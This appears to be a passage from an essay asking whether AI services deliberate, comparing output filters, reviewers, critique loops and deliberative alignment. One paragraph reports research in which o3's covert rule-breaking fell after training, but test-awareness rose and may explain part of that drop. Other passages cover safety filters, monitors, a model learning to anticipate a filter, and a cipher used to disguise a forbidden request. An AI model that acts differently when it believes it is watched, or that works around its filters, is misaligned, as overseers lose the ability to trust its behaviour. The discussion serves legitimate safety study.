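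The experiments do not fully support the argument. The computer only turned on a light, and the participant stopped because they knew that pressing would now earn nothing. But in DeepSeek's case, the signal changed what was on the screen, and the model that had written the answer carried on as before. Participants also had no particular reason to press at one moment rather than another, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports recent evidence that the readiness potential is absent from more deliberate choices. Stopping the foot when the red light came on may have taken no more deliberation than moving it.

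Reimer reports in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that many also objected on philosophical grounds to Libet's picture of an immaterial will acting on the brain. A filter doesn't raise this problem because it is a second network that reads text.

Another limitation of Libet's veto does apply to filters. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* points out that doing the right thing sometimes requires acting, and a veto can only suppress an act. Similarly, a filter can keep the colleague's illness out of the reply but cannot supply better advice about the jobs.

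### What the answer depends on

The disagreement is partly about where to draw the system's boundary. The filter is an outside obstacle if the system is only the writing model, but one of its parts if the system is the whole service. Widening the boundary alone does not produce deliberation, though. A wide enough boundary would include Anthropic's staff, who did deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they compared releasing Fable 5 with very broad biology filters against holding it back for weeks or months. But that comparison was about the filter, and nobody repeats it for each reply.

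Drawing the system's boundary narrowly doesn't settle the question either. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversation right after each reply, naming the kind of harm, if any, and giving a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The same network writes and assesses, so the assessor falls inside even a narrow boundary, but the assessment comes too late to change the reply.

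It is harder to say whether the filter models consequences. Its rules concern harm, so a network trained on them might represent what a reader could do with an answer. It might instead have learned which topics tend to be labeled "harmful", which seems to better explain the block on "What is protein?" Researchers could test this by keeping the topic and wording nearly the same while changing whether the information would help someone planning harm.

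One could still argue that the filter compares two options, passing the reply and blocking it. Suppose a harmful reply that gets through costs *h*, and a harmless reply that the filter blocks costs *b*. If the probability of harm is *p*, passing has an expected cost of *p* · *h* and blocking one of (1 − *p*) · *b*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 1 and *h* is 99, the filter should block any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A filter with this 1% threshold makes the same decisions as someone who compares the expected losses from blocking and allowing each reply. A large safety margin corresponds to a large *h*.

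But the filter contains only the threshold. If a vaccine made some dangerous information nearly harmless, *h* would fall, and someone comparing the two harms would let more replies through. The filter would keep blocking at 1% until a person changed the setting. The people who chose the threshold may have compared the harms, and the filter applies their conclusion, much as AlphaZero's priors store the results of earlier searches. Even a filter that represented both harms would be deliberating only about whether to block, not about which job to recommend.

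Feedback is the clearest difference between the filter and a person who restrains herself. Neither a blocked model nor a vetoed impulse is given reasons, but the person who felt the impulse knows that she held back and can ask what to do instead. The service in the example minimally passes the fourth question, since the check determines whether the reply continues. The probe reads the writing model's activations, so the service also monitors and crudely controls its own processing. It fails the third question because no comparison between the drafts affects which one the student sees. So the service selects without deliberating, unless the writing model has compared the jobs by itself.

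The same kind of filter could do more than block output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding its signals into the sampling process as the model writes. If a higher risk score made a continuation less likely, instead of only ending the reply at a threshold, the two surviving drafts would no longer have to stay in a 3 to 2 ratio. The service would then be weighing drafts by one merit, low risk, but still not by how well the jobs suit the student.

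### Training against a filter

A filter can also affect a model through training. Suppose developers collect the drafts that passed and train the model to imitate them. In the ideal case, the model learns to write the Chicago draft with probability 0.6 and the second Swarthmore draft with probability 0.4. The student sees what she would have seen with redraws, but the filter no longer blocks any drafts and could be switched off.

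Training of this kind changes the model's habits, as rewards change a Skinnerian creature's, but it cannot affect the reply the filter has just judged, because the weights change only afterwards. Blocking stops that reply without changing the habits. Training and blocking can produce refusals that look the same to a user. The small DeepSeek model on Meyer's laptop answered questions about Tiananmen but declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, although no online service was there to block its answer. When DW asked in Chinese about Taiwan's political parties, the answer echoed official slogans, which a filter that can only block could not have written.

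Training could also teach a model to anticipate the filter. A journalist who has worked under a censor for years may leave out a name from habit. She may instead leave it out after weighing the consequences of including it, one of which is that the censor would probably block the article. To find out which case a trained model more closely resembles, researchers could look in its activations for a representation of whether the filter will block the draft, remove that representation while the model writes, and see whether the private email returns to the draft.

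## A reviewer whose objections change the next draft

A reviewer is a separate model or stage whose verdict or reasons help produce the next output. A filter can stop a draft, but it can't give the model that wrote it a reason to write a different one. Suppose the doctoral student has told the chatbot that her father is ill and that she wants to live near him. He lives in Philadelphia, a short train ride from Swarthmore. A reviewer could select the drafts that take this into account, or give the chatbot feedback that its draft leaves out her father.

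### Choosing among finished drafts

Let a draft be good if it takes the father into account, and let 30% of the chatbot's drafts be good. The reviewer accepts 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, and the program shows the student the first draft it accepts. Out of 100 drafts, the reviewer would accept 27 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so

*P*(good | accepted) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

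The program needs about 2.4 drafts on average to get one accepted. Allowing it more drafts cannot raise the 66%, because the search also ends whenever the reviewer accepts a bad draft. A perfect reviewer with five drafts fails only if all five are bad, so it finds a good one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

So far the reviewer has judged each draft by itself, as a filter does. If it instead ranks the five drafts and returns the best, whether a draft reaches the student depends on how it compares with the others. The service then deliberates, provided the ranking reflects the merits of the advice. But ranking doesn't improve the chatbot's writing, so a sixth draft would still be good only 30% of the time.

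The reviewer is often the same model that wrote the draft. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had three sizes of Qwen2.5 solve each maths problem eight times and then choose the best solution. For comparison, a program picked the most common answer among the same eight solutions. On competition problems, the model with 3 billion parameters chose a correct answer 52.0% of the time, and the program 69.3%. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first solution about three quarters of the time.

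Counting solutions doesn't involve judging their merits, which was Keshet's complaint about systems that select by consistency. So a service that compares merits poorly can become more accurate by counting instead.

### Sending back a criticism

A criticism can improve on the 30%. Suppose the program shows the student the first draft if the reviewer accepts it, and otherwise shows her a second draft without further review. Out of 100 first drafts, the reviewer rejects 56 bad ones and 3 good ones. If the second draft is a revision, let *f* be the share of bad drafts that it fixes, and let 90% of good drafts stay good. Then

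good drafts shown = 27 + 56*f* + 2.7

| After a rejection, the chatbot writes | Good drafts shown, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A new draft from scratch | 45 |
| A revision that fixes half of the bad drafts | 58 |
| A revision that fixes 15% of the bad drafts | 38 |

Revision is worthwhile here only if it fixes more than about 27% of the bad drafts. An objection like "She wants to live near her father" might fix that many, but one like "This could be more thoughtful" probably would not.

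*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one language model writes a proof and another lists its errors and gaps, with hints for repairing them. They repeat this until the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The first model keeps notes on failed approaches, but the reviewer starts afresh each time, so the reasoning that led to an error cannot bias the review. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas also searches the literature, so its success may not be due to criticism alone. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a similar system, Aletheia, which divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser.

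### Redrawing and revising at equal cost

Criticising a draft uses computation that could have produced more drafts, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount. Mirzaei compared Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, with taking the most common answer from separate attempts. Both methods used the same number of tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine was less accurate by 3.6 percentage points on school problems and 6.3 on competition problems. Another method, Reflexion, lets the model decide whether its answer needs a second attempt. The smallest model judged its first answer correct every time, so it never tried again.

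*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examined why separate drafts beat successive ones in mathematics and programming, even when the model received error messages from failed tests. The main cause seemed to be that revisions stayed too close to earlier drafts. Qwen3-14B, for example, made the same false claim about sums of cubes in its seventh and eighth solutions to a problem, and both times answered 147 instead of 735. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in three of its eight attempts at another problem, although it kept receiving error messages from the same failed test. Longer prompts did not explain the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did no harm.

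Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found the opposite. Successive attempts beat separate ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of a set of competition problems with successive attempts and 30.0% with separate ones. But Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for such problems. A model that continued from its last attempt could finish its working, while one that started afresh might run out of tokens again. Gu and colleagues set no such limit, which may explain much of the disagreement.

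It also matters whether the criticism contains anything the writer didn't know. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On average, a single attempt solved about 68% of the tasks.

| Information available | Five separate attempts | Five successive attempts |
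|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own judgement (tasks solved by the answer returned) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Test results (tasks solved at least once) | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Revision did better only when the model could see whether its last attempt had passed the tests, and even this kind of feedback isn't always enough. *InteractBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 67.7% of a set of programming problems in up to five rounds of revision using feedback from running its programs, but 70.5% in five separate attempts. Revision was best at fixing faults such as compilation errors.

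Training can improve the criticism. *Critique-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a critic for a 3-billion-parameter model. After revision, 75.9% of the answers to school problems were right, compared with 72.7% after two rounds of Self-Refine. The trained critic was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones (87.4% against 76.5%).

### Deciding when to think again

IBM's SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", adds an overseer that decides how much thought a problem needs. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, described an early design in which fast solvers rely on past experience and slow ones reason. The overseer could accept the fast answer or call a slow solver. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) also let the overseer send feedback and examples back to the fast solver. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Brodsky,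 in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, that one or two such rounds are often enough. Her evaluators can check an answer against a company's policies or ethical standards and send it back for improvement.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests the design on graph colouring, in which linked points in a network must have different colours. A checking program calculates the share of links that satisfy this rule and lists those that don't. In one example, the program reported conflicts among three points, and the model's next attempt created a new conflict elsewhere. On networks of 25 points, the full system solved 42% of the problems, while the slow reasoning model alone solved 2%. But the fast model had up to 15 attempts with exact feedback, and the slow model had one attempt with no feedback, so the difference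 does not measure the value of the feedback.

The overseer could also pass the failed attempts to the slow model. This helped with bugs in code, where the fault is usually in one place, but hurt in graph colouring, where a solution may need changes throughout.

Ricky Sethi and colleagues have proposed a related switch, which moves a model to slower processing when its confidence falls. *Think²* (2026) describes a controller that uses the same model to decide in advance which questions to answer directly and which to send through a slower cycle of checking. A switch that depends on confidence works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong, and it would never have moved Mirzaei's smallest model to slower processing.

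Some people who work on AI alignment divide such methods into three kinds: comparing lines of thought about a problem (deliberation), checking a plan or action before the system carries it out (review), and deciding what is worth thinking about (thought management). SOFAI's evaluators do review, and its overseer does thought management when it calls the slow solver. Jones did thought management when she decided to stop looking for considerations. Review is especially attractive for safety because it can stop an agent from spending a user's money or adopting a harmful subgoal, and can examine important decisions more closely than trivial ones.

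### Intervening before the draft is finished

Suppose a good draft needs three good paragraphs and the chatbot writes each one well with a probability of 0.67. The whole draft is then good about 30% of the time, since 0.67³ ≈ 0.30. With two complete drafts, a perfect reviewer finds a good one 51% of the time. For the same amount of writing, the chatbot could produce two versions of each paragraph, and the reviewer could choose one before the chatbot went on:

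(1 − 0.33²)³ ≈ 0.71

The chance of success rises to 71% because a bad third paragraph no longer means discarding a good first one. But the reviewer has to recognise a promising beginning, which can be harder than judging a finished reply.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this idea using equal amounts of computation. It used Dream-7B, a model that fills in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. A single draft averaged 53.2 on four sets of problems, and choosing among several finished drafts raised this to 55.5. Repeatedly copying the more promising unfinished drafts and dropping others raised it to 57.5. However, the procedure used the model's own confidence to measure promise, so it would also copy a confident mistake.

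Steering could let a reviewer correct the draft without discarding any of it. Suppose a probe produces a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the chatbot's activations represent the father. Whenever the score falls below 0.5, the program adds a pattern *v* that stands for him:

new activations = *h* + 4 · max(0, 0.5 − *s*) · *v*

At a score of 0.3, the program adds the pattern at a strength of 0.8, and at 0.5 or above it adds nothing. The program both monitors the score and adjusts the pattern's strength in response. This feedback was missing when Claude thought about aquariums on request. In Sandmann and colleagues' chess experiment, by contrast, the researchers decided when to steer the network towards a better move.

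As with the high-salary pattern, an experimenter would have to check that the steering affects how the chatbot compares the jobs. If the chatbot learned that the father was about to move to Chicago, the same steering should make it favour the job there.

### Consulting principles learned in training

With deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, a model learns to consult written principles before it answers. The training has three steps:

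1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes reasoning that refers to them.
2. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same kind of reasoning and answer without them.
3. The model practises on further requests, and a second model that can see the rules grades its answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a forbidden request with a cipher. The model decodes it, recalls in its reasoning that the rules forbid helping, and refuses. The grader acted as a reviewer only during training, and the model now raises the objection itself. As with any written reasoning, it is unclear whether the objection causes the refusal, and resampling the sentence about the rule could help to answer this.

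In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on a version of this training meant to reduce covert rule-breaking. It lowered the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the drop may therefore be due to that awareness rather than the principles.

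### One deliberator or a committee?

Committees and juries deliberate, so calling two models that exchange notes a committee doesn't rule out deliberation. It does raise the question of whether the writing model is deliberating or only the service as a whole.

A woman who lists the merits of two jobs in a notebook is deliberating, even though part of the comparison is on paper. An adviser, unlike a notebook, can raise an objection she had not thought of. If she weighs it and changes her mind, she has deliberated with help, but if she copies out whatever he recommends, he has done the deliberating. To tell which case a writing model resembles, an experimenter could mix sound objections with unfounded ones. A model that weighs objections should act on the sound ones and reject the rest, while one that acts on them all leaves the decision to the reviewer. Gu and colleagues found that on mathematics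 problems "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix its mistakes, which suggests that the content of its self-criticism contributed little.

Committee members do not need to share a goal. Opposing lawyers want different verdicts, but their arguments help a jury compare the two sides. The members do need some shared memory, because an objection has to last until the next draft, but they need not share everything. Rethlas's designers say it works better because the reviewer cannot see how the author reached its proof. In Danus, a larger system that grew out of Rethlas, several workers share a record of facts that a reviewer has accepted. One project accumulated 3,157 facts, of which the final proof needed 499. Withdrawing a fact also removes everything that depends on it, so a single objection can change the whole group's work.

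Responsibility is a separate matter, as it was for AlphaZero. A company can be responsible for advice from models that are not.

The objection is stronger against reflection. When a separate reviewer finds an error, the service has checked its own work, but the model that wrote the draft has not caught the mistake, just as a pupil has not caught an error that her teacher marks. This is true even if the same network fills both roles, because a fresh copy that sees only the draft has no more information about the thinking behind it than any other reader would.

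### Errors that both models share

Suppose both models wrongly place Swarthmore several hours from Philadelphia. The writer will count the distance against the job, and the reviewer will approve. If a draft gets the distance right, the reviewer may ask the writer to change it. If shared errors like this raised the share of bad drafts that the reviewer accepts from 20% to 60%, the first accepted draft would be good only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) ≈ 39% of the time.

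Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both. If instead 15% of errors are invisible to both, and each reviewer independently misses about 6% of the rest, each still misses about 20% overall, but about 15% of errors get past both.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft. A reviewing system called OSVerify then found an error, although it used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the twelve checks had been independent and each had a 60% chance of missing the error, all of them would have missed it only 0.2% of the time. This is one case, and the error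 may have been very hard to see, but the result suggests that the checks were far from independent.

OSVerify uses one agent to look for possible errors in each part of a solution and a second to judge whether each error is real. In tests on research problems with the open model gpt-oss-120b, it rejected 58.0% of wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of right ones. A vote among 16 separate judgements by the same model rejected 35.9% of wrong solutions. Changing how the model looked for errors therefore helped more than repeatedly asking it the same question.

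A reviewer can also use something outside the models. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes review by a language model, which Danus relies on, from formal proof checking, in which a program tests every step against the rules of logic. No such program exists for career advice, but the reviewer could look up Swarthmore on a map, which gives the right distance even if both models are wrong.
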